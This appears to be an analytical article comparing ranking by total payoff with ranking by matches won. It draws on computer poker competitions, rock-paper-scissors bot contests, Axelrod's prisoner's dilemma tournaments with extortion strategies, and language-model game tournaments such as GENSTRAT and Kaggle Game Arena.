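Lucky7 finished first by total bankroll despite losing to four of its six opponents. The program player.kappa lost to everyone except POMPEIA and still finished fourth. It lost 5.1 big blinds per hand to SartreNL but won 17.8 per hand from POMPEIA. Hyperborean, which beat all six opponents, won only 2.1 per hand from POMPEIA.

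Little.Rock, by the Australian programmer Rod Byrnes, won the no-limit bankroll event in 2012. A member of the Alberta team wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament* that Little.Rock had won by taking many chips from weaker entries, while Hyperborean never lost a match. The pairwise results are consistent with this. Two of Little.Rock's nine opponents, Azure Sky and UNI-mb, supplied 79% of its net winnings. Without those two, Little.Rock still leads, with 0.30 big blinds per hand to Hyperborean's 0.27. Hyperborean passes it, by 0.22 to 0.13, only when the next weakest program is also removed.

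A weak entrant changes the order only if the stronger programs win different amounts from it. In the 2010 limit event, longhorn had by far the worst result, losing 1.44 small bets per hand, but it barely affected the order of the top six programs by chips because they all took between 1.42 and 1.48 from it. ASVP lost much less overall, but the same six took between 0.46 and 0.76 from it. Those differences explain most of the bankroll winner PULPO's lead over Rockhopper. Rockhopper beat every opponent and won the runoff, while PULPO lost very narrowly to all four programs that finished above it in the runoff.

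### The two lists over ten events

The table below treats a team's separate entries for the two rules as one program. Averages are in small bets per hand for the limit events and the 2008 no-limit event, and in big blinds per hand for the other no-limit events. All runoffs were scored by chips except the 2008 limit runoff, which was scored by wins.

| Event | Programs ranked | First by total bankroll | First by instant runoff | Rank correlation | Lowest average |
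|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 limit | 9 | GS4-Beta | Hyperborean08-Equilibrium | 0.78 | −0.70 |
| 2008 no-limit | 4 | Tartanian2 | Hyperborean08 | 0.20 | −3.36 |
| 2009 limit | 13 | MANZANA | GGValuta | 0.91 | −0.53 |
| 2010 limit | 13 | PULPO | Rockhopper | 0.84 | −1.44 |
| 2010 no-limit | 5 | Tartanian4 | Hyperborean | 0.20 | −5.36 |
| 2011 limit | 19 | Calamari | Hyperborean | 0.94 | −0.76 |
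| 2011 no-limit | 7 | Lucky7 | Hyperborean | 0.43 | −6.46 |
| 2012 limit | 11 | Slumbot | Slumbot | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| 2012 no-limit | 10 | Little.Rock | Hyperborean | 0.88 | −1.83 |
| 2017 no-limit | 13 | Intermission | Intermission | 0.92 | −0.56 |

The lists disagree most in the three no-limit events where one program lost more than 3 bets per hand, partly because of the betting rules. Limit games usually cap the number of raises in a round (Sonawane and Chheda, 2024, *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker*). If each of the four rounds allows four bets, and bets double in the last two rounds, a player can lose at most 24 small bets in a limit hand. In the 2010 no-limit event, each player started every hand with 200 big blinds and could lose them all.

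But those three events also had the fewest entrants. With four entrants, one weak program accounts for a third of every other program's average, compared with a twelfth when there are 13. Ten events are too few to separate the effect of field size from the effect of how weak the worst program was.

The 2012 limit event came closest to having no weak programs. The lowest average was −0.04 small bets per hand, and the two rankings almost matched. In three-player limit that year, the organisers again got the same order from both rules. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) reports that Hyperborean won both divisions by significant margins, averaging 0.028 big blinds per game against −0.004 for the runner-up, Little.Rock.

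Two scoring rules can give highly correlated results but different winners. In the 2011 limit event, the correlation was 0.94, but Calamari won under one rule and Hyperborean under the other.

### Luck that looked like a disagreement

In February 2016 the organisers announced that Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8 had won the no-limit total bankroll event but finished third in the runoff (Spice, 2016, *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest*). It looked like another program that did well against the field but less well against the strongest programs.

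The top four programs were so close that the organisers ran extra matches to separate them, but a software error gave every extra match the same sequence of cards. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, explained that he had generated 64-bit random seeds, while the dealing program took 32-bit ones. Replaying the same cards averages out the programs' own random choices but not the luck of those deals. Waugh put the effective sample size at two.

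The organisers ran new matches, and Baby Tartanian8 moved from third to first, ahead of Slumbot and Act1. Spice and Froelich later reported in *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition* that it had won under both rules.

The organisers needed so many hands because the corrected margins were small. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), a study of how exploitable such programs are, reports that Slumbot lost to the winner by 0.012 big blinds per hand, plus or minus 0.010. If that range is a 95% interval and payoffs have a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, an interval that narrow requires about 6 million independent hands.

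In 2017 the total bankroll ranking was the uncertain one. Intermission won it with 0.330 big blinds per hand to PokerBot5's 0.327, but Waugh reported just over 65% confidence in that order and said that resolving it would cost too much. A bankroll score depends on matches against all the entrants, whereas an organiser can settle a close place in the runoff by running more matches between the few programs involved.

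PokerBot5 finished only fifth in the runoff. It lost an average of 0.21 big blinds per hand to the four programs above it. Since its average over the whole field was +0.33, it must have won about 0.60 per hand from the eight below it. With slightly better luck it would have been bankroll champion, but it would still have finished fifth in the runoff just as clearly.

The organisers also marked some places as unresolved. According to the University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group's notes on the 2014 no-limit event, the differences between Prelude, Hyperborean and Slumbot in the runoff were not statistically significant, nor were those between Nyx, Prelude and Slumbot by total bankroll.

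### Programs built for one rule

Two lists can also differ because they contain different programs. In 2007, the University of Alberta won both limit events, with Hyperborean07 in the equilibrium event and Qeqbot in the bankroll event. From 2010, some teams added "TBR" or "IRO" to their entries' names to show which rule each was for. When the programs differ, comparing the official lists mixes the effect of the scoring rule with the effect of program design.

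For some events, the pairwise results can separate the effect of the scoring rule from the effect of teams entering different programs in each division. In the 2010 no-limit event, the official bankroll and runoff rankings have a correlation of only 0.2. When the programs entered for total bankroll are ranked by instant runoff instead, the order is Hyperborean, Tartanian4, SartreNL, PokerBotSLO and c4tw, and the correlation with the bankroll ranking is 0.5. Some of the official disagreement therefore came from teams entering different programs, but Hyperborean still overtakes Tartanian4 when the programs stay the same. In the 2011 no-limit event, the same check reproduces the official runoff order exactly. IEEE Spectrum reported before the 2012 event that Alberta had submitted one program to both divisions, so the no-limit comparison for that year needs no adjustment for Hyperborean.

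A program designed for one scoring rule did not always do better under that rule. The bankroll version of Tartanian4 beat the runoff version by 0.08 big blinds per hand and lost less to Hyperborean. Based on the recorded results, the bankroll version would have finished second in the runoff, where the version Carnegie Mellon entered finished third.

Alberta had the opposite experience in the 2012 limit event. Its bankroll entry created new strategies during play to exploit its opponents, while its runoff entry played an approximate equilibrium. Against the same ten opponents, the exploiting program averaged 0.007 small bets per hand and the equilibrium program averaged 0.023. The equilibrium program would have finished second by chips instead of fourth. The team member writing in IEEE Spectrum suspected that many of the other entries were also close to equilibrium, which left little to exploit.

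### Skill, or an accident of who entered

One can read the results in favour of total bankroll. A good poker player should be able to take chips from weak players, and much of a professional's income depends on it. A program that wins 2 big blinds per hand from a weak opponent, when another program wins 5, has missed an opportunity. On this reading, instant runoff discards evidence about an ability that the organisers explicitly wanted to test.

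The opposing argument is that the weak programs were in the field because someone submitted them, not because anyone chose them to represent anything. The University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group (2010) describes the entrants as a mix of researchers and hobbyists. Tartanian2 was a champion or a clear third depending on whether Ballarat was entered. How much a program wins from a very weak opponent can also depend on a design detail. Rubin's entry in the 2010 no-limit event, SartreNL, had no all-in bet. It came second in the runoff but fourth by chips won, and it took only 2.2 big blinds per hand from c4tw, about a quarter of what Tartanian4 took. Rubin thinks the missing bet was the most likely reason.

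If beating weak opponents is a real skill, a program that does it well against one should tend to do it well against others. The 2011 limit event is a good test because it had several weak programs. The ten leading programs by chips rank in exactly the same order by their winnings from TellBot as by their winnings from Tiltnet. That order's correlation with their winnings from POMPEIA is 0.90. Sartre and Calamari took the most from all three. Among the seven leading programs in the 2012 no-limit event, Little.Rock took the most from each of the event's three weakest programs, and Spewy Louie took the second most.

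Other events give less support. In the 2010 limit event, the ten leading programs' winnings from ASVP and from longhorn had a correlation of about −0.2, although their winnings from longhorn varied little. In 2011, player.kappa's very large profit from POMPEIA did not carry over to other opponents.

The best of these results suggest an ability that carries over from one weak opponent to another, and a leaderboard that ignores it is incomplete. But how much that ability adds to a chip total still depends on which opponents enter. Sartre came second by chips in the 2011 limit event, winning 0.281 small bets per hand. Rubin entered almost the same program in 2012, when there were no very weak opponents, and it came eighth with 0.002. Its runoff rank also fell, from fourth to eighth, so stronger competition, Rubin's explanation, must account for part of the drop.

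## Repeated rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma: total payoff against matches won

In the poker tournaments, luck and changes in the entrants made the effect of the scoring rule hard to see. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by using small programs that play simple games, because they can rerun every pairing thousands of times. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, like heads-up poker. The prisoner's dilemma is general-sum, and the choice between scoring by payoff and scoring by wins matters much more there.

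### Rock-paper-scissors programs

Darse Billings of the University of Alberta ran two programming competitions in rock-paper-scissors, or RoShamBo, in September 1999 and July 2000, according to ICGA's *Roshambo*. A match lasted 1,000 throws, with 1 point for winning a throw and −1 for losing it. The entrants in the first competition played each other and a set of exploitable "dummy bots" (Billings, 2000).

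Good programs could win points from the dummy bots. Random play, the equilibrium strategy, is safe against every opponent, but on average it gains nothing from one that plays rock 1,000 times in a row. To collect those 1,000 points, a program has to detect the pattern and respond to it, which makes its own play partly predictable.

Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won the first competition. It makes several predictions of the opponent's next throw, allows for the ways the opponent may be predicting its own throws, and follows whichever approach would have scored best so far. Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg, which won the second, extends the same method with more predictors.

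A ranking by matches won would need a rule for draws, because a random player finishes ahead of any opponent, however good, in about 49% of 1,000-throw matches. A random player ties a third of its throws on average, so its total has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 2/3), or about 26 points. If the organiser treats any result within 50 points as a draw, about 95% of its matches become draws.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) turned 43 bots from the competitions into a benchmark, with 1,000 matches for each pairing. It measured each bot's population return, which is its average points per match over the whole field, and its within-population exploitability, which is the average number of points it loses to whichever of the 43 bots does best against it. The combined score is population return minus exploitability.

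| Bot | Population return (rank) | Within-population exploitability (rank, lowest first) | Rank by combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 (1) | 3.6 (2) | 1 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 (2) | 5.0 (3) | 2 |
| Phasenbott | 232.2 (3) | 111.7 (17) | 7 |
| Halbot | 212.4 (4) | 176.2 (18) | 15 |
| Russrocker4 | 172.3 (8) | 529.8 (35) | 29 |
| Markovbails | 111.2 (21) | 17.6 (5) | 11 |
| Randbot (random play) | 0.2 (27) | 1.2 (1) | 17 |
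| Rockbot (always rock) | −610.1 (42) | 1,000.0 (43) | 42 |

The average exploitability is 316.1. Randbot's measured value of 1.2 is sampling noise, since its true exploitability is zero. Russrocker4 does well against the field but loses to one opponent by about 530 points a match. A count of matches won would treat that the same as a loss by 60 points.

Greenberg and Iocaine Powder are near the top on both return and exploitability, so a program can exploit weak opponents without exposing itself much. For most bots, the combined rank depends on how heavily exploitability counts. Predbot, with a return of 167 and an exploitability of 268, ranks below random play when the two count equally, but would rank above it if exploitability counted for less than about 0.63 as much as return. The exploitability measure also understates the risk, because it considers only opponents in the field. When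 Lanctot and colleagues trained new programs to beat each bot, the average exploitability rose to 420.

Their tests of Chinchilla, a family of language models, allow points and matches to be compared directly. The researchers asked each model to predict the opponent's next throw, then played the throw that would beat the predicted one. In the table, a pairing counts as won or lost according to the average over ten matches.

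| Model size | Average points per match | Pairings won–lost | Won–drawn–lost, with a 50-point draw rule | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 198.6 | 29–14 | 21–15–7 | 165.4 |
| 70 billion parameters | 201.0 | 28–15 | 22–21–0 | 45.8 |

The two models are almost level on points, and the smaller one wins one more pairing. Under the draw rule, the larger model is unbeaten and the smaller one has seven losses. This difference doesn't show in the points totals because both models earn most of their points against very weak bots. The larger model gets two-thirds of its net total from six of them. The smaller one stays close on points largely because it earns 411 more points per match than the larger model against one bot, Inocencio.

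### The prisoner's dilemma: winning means defecting more often

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. These are the usual payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the opponent does, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the same players meet for many turns, each can reward cooperation and punish defection.

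The payoffs differ only when one player defects alone, which puts that player 5 points ahead. If the players defect D₁ and D₂ times over a match, the first player's margin is therefore

5(D₁ − D₂).

A program wins a match by defecting more often than its opponent. Turns on which both defect don't affect who wins, because they add one to each program's count of defections. If the programs' moves don't depend on the payoffs, changing the numbers in the matrix can change which program has the highest total score but not who wins each match.

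Tit-for-tat cooperates on the first turn and then copies the opponent's previous move. It therefore defects as often as the opponent, or one time fewer if the opponent defects on the last turn. So it either ties or loses by exactly 5 points.

Suppose two players each play 200 turns against tit-for-tat. One always defects and wins 204–199. The other cooperates until the last turn, then defects, and wins 602–597. A scoring rule based on wins or margin ranks the two players equally, although the second earned almost three times as many points.

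### Axelrod's tournaments, rescored

In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a tournament with 200 turns per match. Fourteen programs entered, and he added one that moved at random. Each program also played a copy of itself. Tit-for-tat won on total points.

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the scores and reranks the programs by matches won. The rank correlation with the ranking by points is −0.10, so the two orders are practically unrelated. The same scores can also be used to rank the programs by margin, and each of the three rules has a different winner.

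| Program | Points per match (rank) | Matches won, of 14 (rank) | Mean margin (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 504 (1) | 0 (15) | −2.1 (12) |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 (2) | 11 (2) | +50.3 (5) |
| Friedman | 473 (7) | 5 (8) | +61.9 (1) |
| Feld | 328 (11) | 10 (tied 3) | +41.9 (7) |
| Joss | 304 (12) | 12 (1) | +18.3 (10) |
| Random | 276 (15) | 1 (tied 13) | −265.2 (15) |

(Rapoport and colleagues credit Feld with 12 wins, but the scores they print give Joss 12 and Feld 10.)

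Joss plays like tit-for-tat, except that it answers cooperation with defection one time in ten. When it played tit-for-tat, each of these defections set off retaliation, and the two programs spent much of the match defecting against each other. Joss won 230–225, but it scored about 370 points less than the 600 that two copies of tit-for-tat each earn by cooperating throughout.

Friedman's program cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. It leads on margin mainly because it beat the random program 598–108. If the random program is excluded, the largest margin belongs to Feld, which becomes steadily less likely to return cooperation as the match goes on. This fits *Nice Guys Finish Last—Sometimes* (Behr, 1981), which rescored Axelrod's results by victories and by average margin. The most successful programs under those rules usually cooperated until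 provoked but occasionally took advantage of cooperative opponents.

In general-sum games, a player scored on margin benefits from giving up 1 point whenever the opponent loses more than 1 as a result. Equal gains for both players don't count under this rule. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises each player's payoff by 2 points a turn but leaves the margin unchanged.

Tit-for-tat's first place on points also depended on the field. The eight programs that never defected first scored close to 600 against each other, so their scores against the other opponents determined their order. Axelrod called two of those opponents, Downing and Graaskamp, "kingmakers". Tit-for-tat scored 597 against each. Removing both and recomputing the totals drops it from first to eighth of 13. Rapoport and colleagues also tried every way of dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five, with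 the group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%.

Axelrod's second tournament had 63 programs, and tit-for-tat won again. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in 63% of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's more elaborate variant came first in 31%. When they added many newer strategies, they found that the original field had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat.

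### Extortion and generosity

In 2012, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a similar tournament with 19 strategies. They wanted to test zero-determinant strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson had introduced that year. A player using one cooperates with a probability that depends only on the previous turn, set to force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs.

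One of them, Extort-2, cooperates with probability 8/9 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone and 1/3 after defecting alone. After mutual defection it never cooperates. If *x* is its average payoff per turn and *y* is the opponent's, these probabilities guarantee in the long run that

*x* − 1 = 2(*y* − 1).

Extort-2 therefore gains twice as much as its opponent above the 1 point that mutual defection pays. The generous strategy ZDGTFT-2 has probabilities of 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4 for the same four situations, which give

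*x* − 3 = 2(*y* − 3).

ZDGTFT-2's average payoff falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 points a turn by twice as much as its opponent's does. Two players can't average more than 6 points a turn between them, so its opponent can't average more than 3, and ZDGTFT-2 can never be ahead in the long run.

Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* gives the ranks of most strategies in the tournament. The result for always-defect comes from *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017).

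| Strategy | Rank by average score | Rank by matches won |
|---|---|---|
| ZDGTFT-2 | 1 | 16 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (sometimes forgives) | 2 | 18 |
| Tit-for-two-tats (retaliates after two defections) | 3 | Probably 19 |
| Random | 8 | 8 |
| Hard Joss | 16 | 4 |
| Extort-2 | 18 | 2 |
| Always defect | 19 | 1 |

Over the 16 strategies with both ranks, the correlation is −0.81, so ranking by wins comes close to turning the leaderboard upside down.

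Five of these strategies are enough to reproduce the pattern. Tit-for-tat keeps the two long-run payoffs equal, so *x* = *y*. Extort-2 enforces *x* − 1 = 2(*y* − 1), so when the two play each other, both payoffs must be 1 and the match ends in permanent defection. The same reasoning gives tit-for-tat and ZDGTFT-2 3 points each when they play each other. The table shows the row strategy's long-run payoff per turn, and each average includes a match against a copy of itself.

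| Strategy | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against ZDGTFT-2 | Against Extort-2 | Against always defect | Average | Opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDGTFT-2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.78 | 2.29 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1.89 | 1 | 1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Extort-2 | 3.50 | 1 | 2.33 | 1 | 1 | 1.77 | 2 |

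Extort-2 beats ZDGTFT-2 by 2.33 points a turn to 1.67, but ZDGTFT-2 scores 3 points a turn in three of its five matches. Extort-2 scores only 1 point a turn in three of its matches, including its match against a copy of itself.

Larger tournaments give the same result. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament of 204 strategies. Always-defect won 93% of its matches but came 203rd by score, and Extort-2 won 85% but came 200th. The highest-scoring strategy won 23% of its matches.

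Extortion can still bring a high payoff if the opponent gives in. In the experiments in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, people played 60 rounds against a program. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but earned only €0.19 to €0.21 per round, while the generous programs earned about €0.24 even though their opponents outscored them. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found the same advantage for generosity when people didn't know they were facing a computer. When they did know and played 500 rounds, extortion earned 2.94 points per round and generosity 2.26. So which strategy earns more depends on how the opponent responds to unfair treatment, whereas extortion is designed to outscore its opponent in either case.

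### Random errors in play

Errors lower tit-for-tat's payoff. If one of two copies defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a turn instead of 3. Further errors can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In the long run, all four combinations of moves are equally common, and each copy averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a turn. An accidental defection can also put tit-for-tat ahead of its opponent, so it can win a match, which it never does without errors.

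In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times without errors, then 50,000 times with a 5% chance that any move was reversed. In the error-free runs, no strategy ranked in the top 15 by both score and matches won. The highest scorer won about 48 of its 175 matches, while always-defect won about 162.

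With errors, one strategy ranked among the top strategies both by score and by matches won: Spiteful Tit For Tat, which defects permanently after its opponent defects twice in a row. The highest scorer, a strategy designed to handle errors, won about 103 matches. Wins increased partly because two cooperative programs no longer tie at 3 points a turn, so most of their matches now have a winner. Errors also lead to long runs of defection by unforgiving programs, which helps those programs win matches. Always-defect and its close relatives still won the most matches and still missed the top 15 by score.

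Errors in play reduce the conflict between total payoff and matches won but don't remove it. Rapoport and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45 between points and matches won in a 2004 tournament with errors and 223 programs. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* reports that the best scorers also cooperate less when moves can go wrong, perhaps because they are more cautious or because they keep retaliating after accidental defections.

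### When finishing ahead is the point

Rapoport and colleagues argue that Axelrod's decision to rank programs by total points was unusual for a tournament. Chess organisers, for example, don't rank players by the pieces they capture. By this reasoning, it is odd for a program that never wins a match to win the tournament. They also suspect, from the descriptions of the programs, that most entrants were trying to win individual matches.

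But Axelrod's rules told entrants to maximise points, and the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are supposed to represent what the players want. Capturing a piece in chess has value only because it helps to win the game. If players of the prisoner's dilemma also care only about finishing ahead, their real payoffs are the margins:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0 | −5 |
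| **Defect** | +5 | 0 |

Scored by margin, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a zero-sum game with no dilemma. Defecting is always 5 points better than cooperating, and mutual cooperation is worth no more than mutual defection. The tournament therefore tests skill at a different game, in which always defecting is an equilibrium strategy.

That different game suits a true contest, such as an election or two firms competing for a single contract. Behr concludes that players must fit their strategy to their objective, and the experiments suggest that people may do this. According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, a bonus for being more competitive makes extortion harder to discourage. An organiser who ranks agents by wins in a general-sum game gives them the same kind of incentive, and should expect agents that know the scoring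 rule to cooperate less.

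## Language models ranked by chips and by wins

A language model reads the rules and its objective in a prompt rather than being built for one game, so an organiser can tell it to maximise chips and then score the same matches by wins. Shadarevian and colleagues did this in GENSTRAT, their tournament of computer-generated betting games. Most public poker leaderboards for language models use a single rule, but Kaggle Game Arena has changed from chips to wins within a year.

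### GENSTRAT: 50 new betting games

Models may have read a lot about poker in training, so Shadarevian and colleagues wrote a program that generates new two-player zero-sum card games. It varies the deck, the hands and the betting rounds, and it can add auctions or chances to look at the opponent's cards. One game uses a deck of eight cards. Each player starts with 10 chips, puts 3 in the pot and receives three cards. Certain hands let a player secretly look at one of the opponent's cards. Up to two rounds of betting follow, and players can bet any number of chips in the first.

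The team tried 12,351 random seeds, kept the 2,000 games that passed its checks, and chose 50 that covered a wide range of complexity. Twelve models then played 40,412 matches, each a single deal in which a model makes only two or three decisions on average. The two models play each deal twice, swapping seats, so the matches form 20,206 pairs. If both models play each seat the same way, the two results cancel.

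The schedule was uneven, partly because some models are expensive to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro met all 11 opponents, but the three newest models met only three to five each, so a plain average would mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored its opponents by about 0.58 chips per match, while Claude Fable 5.1 roughly broke even. But Gemini 2.5 Pro played 720 of its 4,700 paired deals against Llama 3.3 70B, by far the weakest model, which Claude Fable 5.1 never met. The regression on chip margins described in the first section corrects for this by estimating all the models' strengths together, and it puts Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

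The table gives the ratings without Llama, which lost to every opponent by 1.8 to 3.5 chips per match. The ratings add up to zero, and the difference between two models' ratings is the predicted chip margin between them. The last column counts the opponents that each model outscored on average.

| Model | Rating (chips per match) | Paired deals | Opponents outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.49 | 530 | 2 of 3 |
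| GPT-5.4 | +0.41 | 2,066 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.40 | 500 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.35 | 4,525 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.20 | 680 | 3 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.18 | 1,759 | 5 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.06 | 3,980 | 5 of 7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.17 | 4,217 | 3 of 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.35 | 3,980 | 2 of 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.66 | 4,205 | 1 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.79 | 4,014 | 0 of 7 |

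Putting Llama back only swaps the positions of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the 2008 no-limit poker event, by contrast, removing the weakest program reversed the order of the other three.

The order at the top is uncertain. The 95% intervals are 0.32 to 0.50 for GPT-5.4, 0.20 to 0.61 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.28 to 0.43 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-6 Astra's interval overlaps all three. The head-to-head results form a cycle, in which GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.4 by 0.02 chips per match, GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.20, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra by 0.05. Two of those margins are very small, so the cycle is probably noise.

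### The same matches scored by wins

Shadarevian and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to wins, leaving out ties. This ranking favours models that win often but by small amounts. Its correlation with the chip ranking is 0.77, as given in the first section. That corresponds to a typical shift of about 2.3 places, so at least one model must have moved three places or more.

Two other checks help to put this number in context.

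| Change to the chip ranking | Correlation with the original | Typical shift (places) |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the payoffs in each game | 0.97 | 0.9 |
| Use only 12 of the 50 games, chosen at random | 0.94 (median) | 1.2 |
| Score wins instead of chips | 0.77 | 2.3 |

Counting wins stops high-stakes games from dominating the total, and it also ignores the size of each win within a game. Rescaling does only the first and hardly affects the order, so most of the disagreement between the two rankings must come from ignoring the size of wins. Ignoring size also changes the models' ranks more than discarding three-quarters of the games does.

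Some of the movement could still be noise, since the chip ratings don't clearly separate the top six models. But if those six were ordered at random and the other six stayed in place, the expected correlation would be 0.88, and it would be 0.77 or lower less than 2% of the time. Some of the lower six models have therefore probably moved too.

The latest version of the paper doesn't list which models moved. An earlier version, with nine models and 36,937 matches, lists four. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were fourth and seventh by chips but scored high on wins because they won often by small margins. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the top two by chips but scored lower on wins because they won less often, by larger margins. In the final data, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite outscored only Qwen 3.5 and Llama, so its frequent wins evidently did not make it profitable.

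Ties also matter, because many paired deals cancel exactly. The tournament gives 600 average margins, one for each model in each game. Of these, 68 are exactly zero, and in 59 of them every paired deal cancelled. Suppose two models play 100 paired deals and 90 cancel. Model A wins eight of the remaining deals by 2 chips each, and model B wins the other two by 10 chips each. If the organiser drops the ties, A wins 80% of the remaining deals. If each tie counts as half a win, A's share is only 53%. B is ahead on chips, 20 to 16.

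Counting single matches can also hide the differences that paired deals are meant to reveal. Suppose model A wins 6 chips with the better cards and loses 3 with the worse ones. Each model has won one match, but A is 3 chips ahead after both have played the same cards. The nine-model version counted any positive margin in a single match as a win, so the Bradley-Terry model treated such a pair as even.

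### A rule the models were not given

Shadarevian and colleagues use the chip ranking as their main one partly because they had instructed the models to maximise expected chips. Ranking by wins arguably judges the models by a rule that wasn't in their instructions. They also say that a chip margin contains more information than a bare win.

The objection is especially strong when a match is a single deal. Take the game with the 3-chip ante, and suppose a model has one chance in ten of holding the better hand when its opponent bets the remaining 7 chips. If the model folds, it loses its 3 chips. If it calls, its expected payoff is

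0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 chips.

Folding saves 5 chips on average, so a model that follows its instructions folds. But folding gives the opponent the pot and is certain to lose the match, while calling wins it one time in ten. A model playing only for wins should therefore hardly ever fold. The win ranking counts every correct fold as a defeat, the same as a call that loses many chips.

In one three-card game, an equilibrium player who holds the jack bluffs with probability 9/13. GPT-6 Astra calculated this probability and bluffed against Llama, which called every time, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff. Astra ranked first overall, but its strength in this game was −0.95 chips per match. A Bradley-Terry model counts each of those six-chip losses the same as a one-chip loss.

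The win ranking still accurately describes how often each model won. It might interest someone who cares only about winning and can't change the model's instructions. But it doesn't show which model would win most often if each were told to maximize its wins. The two versions of DouZero, the Dou Dizhu program, played quite differently after training on different objectives, and language models might also play differently if instructed differently.

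An organiser could test this by having the same models play the same deals twice, once told to maximise chips and once told to win as many matches as possible. Scoring both sets of matches by chips and by wins would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models' style and how much from the instruction. GENSTRAT used only one of the two instructions, so its 0.77 comes from scoring the same play in two ways.

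### Kaggle Game Arena: chips in February, wins in November

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, run Game Arena, where language models play each other at several games. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *Game Arena* a heads-up no-limit hold'em tournament between ten models available in February 2026. Each pair played 20,000 hands, a total of 900,000.

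The models played episodes of 100 hands, with stacks reset to 100 big blinds after every hand. Within an episode, each model received the full history of earlier hands and saw both players' cards after every hand, so it could adapt to its opponent. The models then played the same 100 deals with seats and cards swapped.

The organisers consulted professional poker players and used the prompt to instruct each model to maximise its overall expected value, starting from equilibrium play and departing from it only to exploit an opponent. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that without this instruction, a model might reasonably protect its bankroll or play for entertainment, and its results would then understate its strength. Their main measure, bb/100, matches the instruction.

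| Model | Expected payoff (bb/100) | Hands played voluntarily | Big blinds folded to a raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 96% | 8% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 89% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 92% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 83% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 87% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 69% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 79% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 55% | 44% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 81% | 23% |
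| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 90% | 21% |

The organisers also published the share of matches that each model won against each opponent. GPT-5.2 ranks first by both chips and wins, and it won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent. Second-placed o3 lost only to GPT-5.2 and tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Grok 4 finished third by chips, but it won more than half its matches against only three of its nine opponents. Those three included GPT-5 mini but not GPT-5.2 or o3. Grok 4 therefore failed to beat four of the seven models that finished below it by chips. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its high chip total to large margins in favourable pairings.

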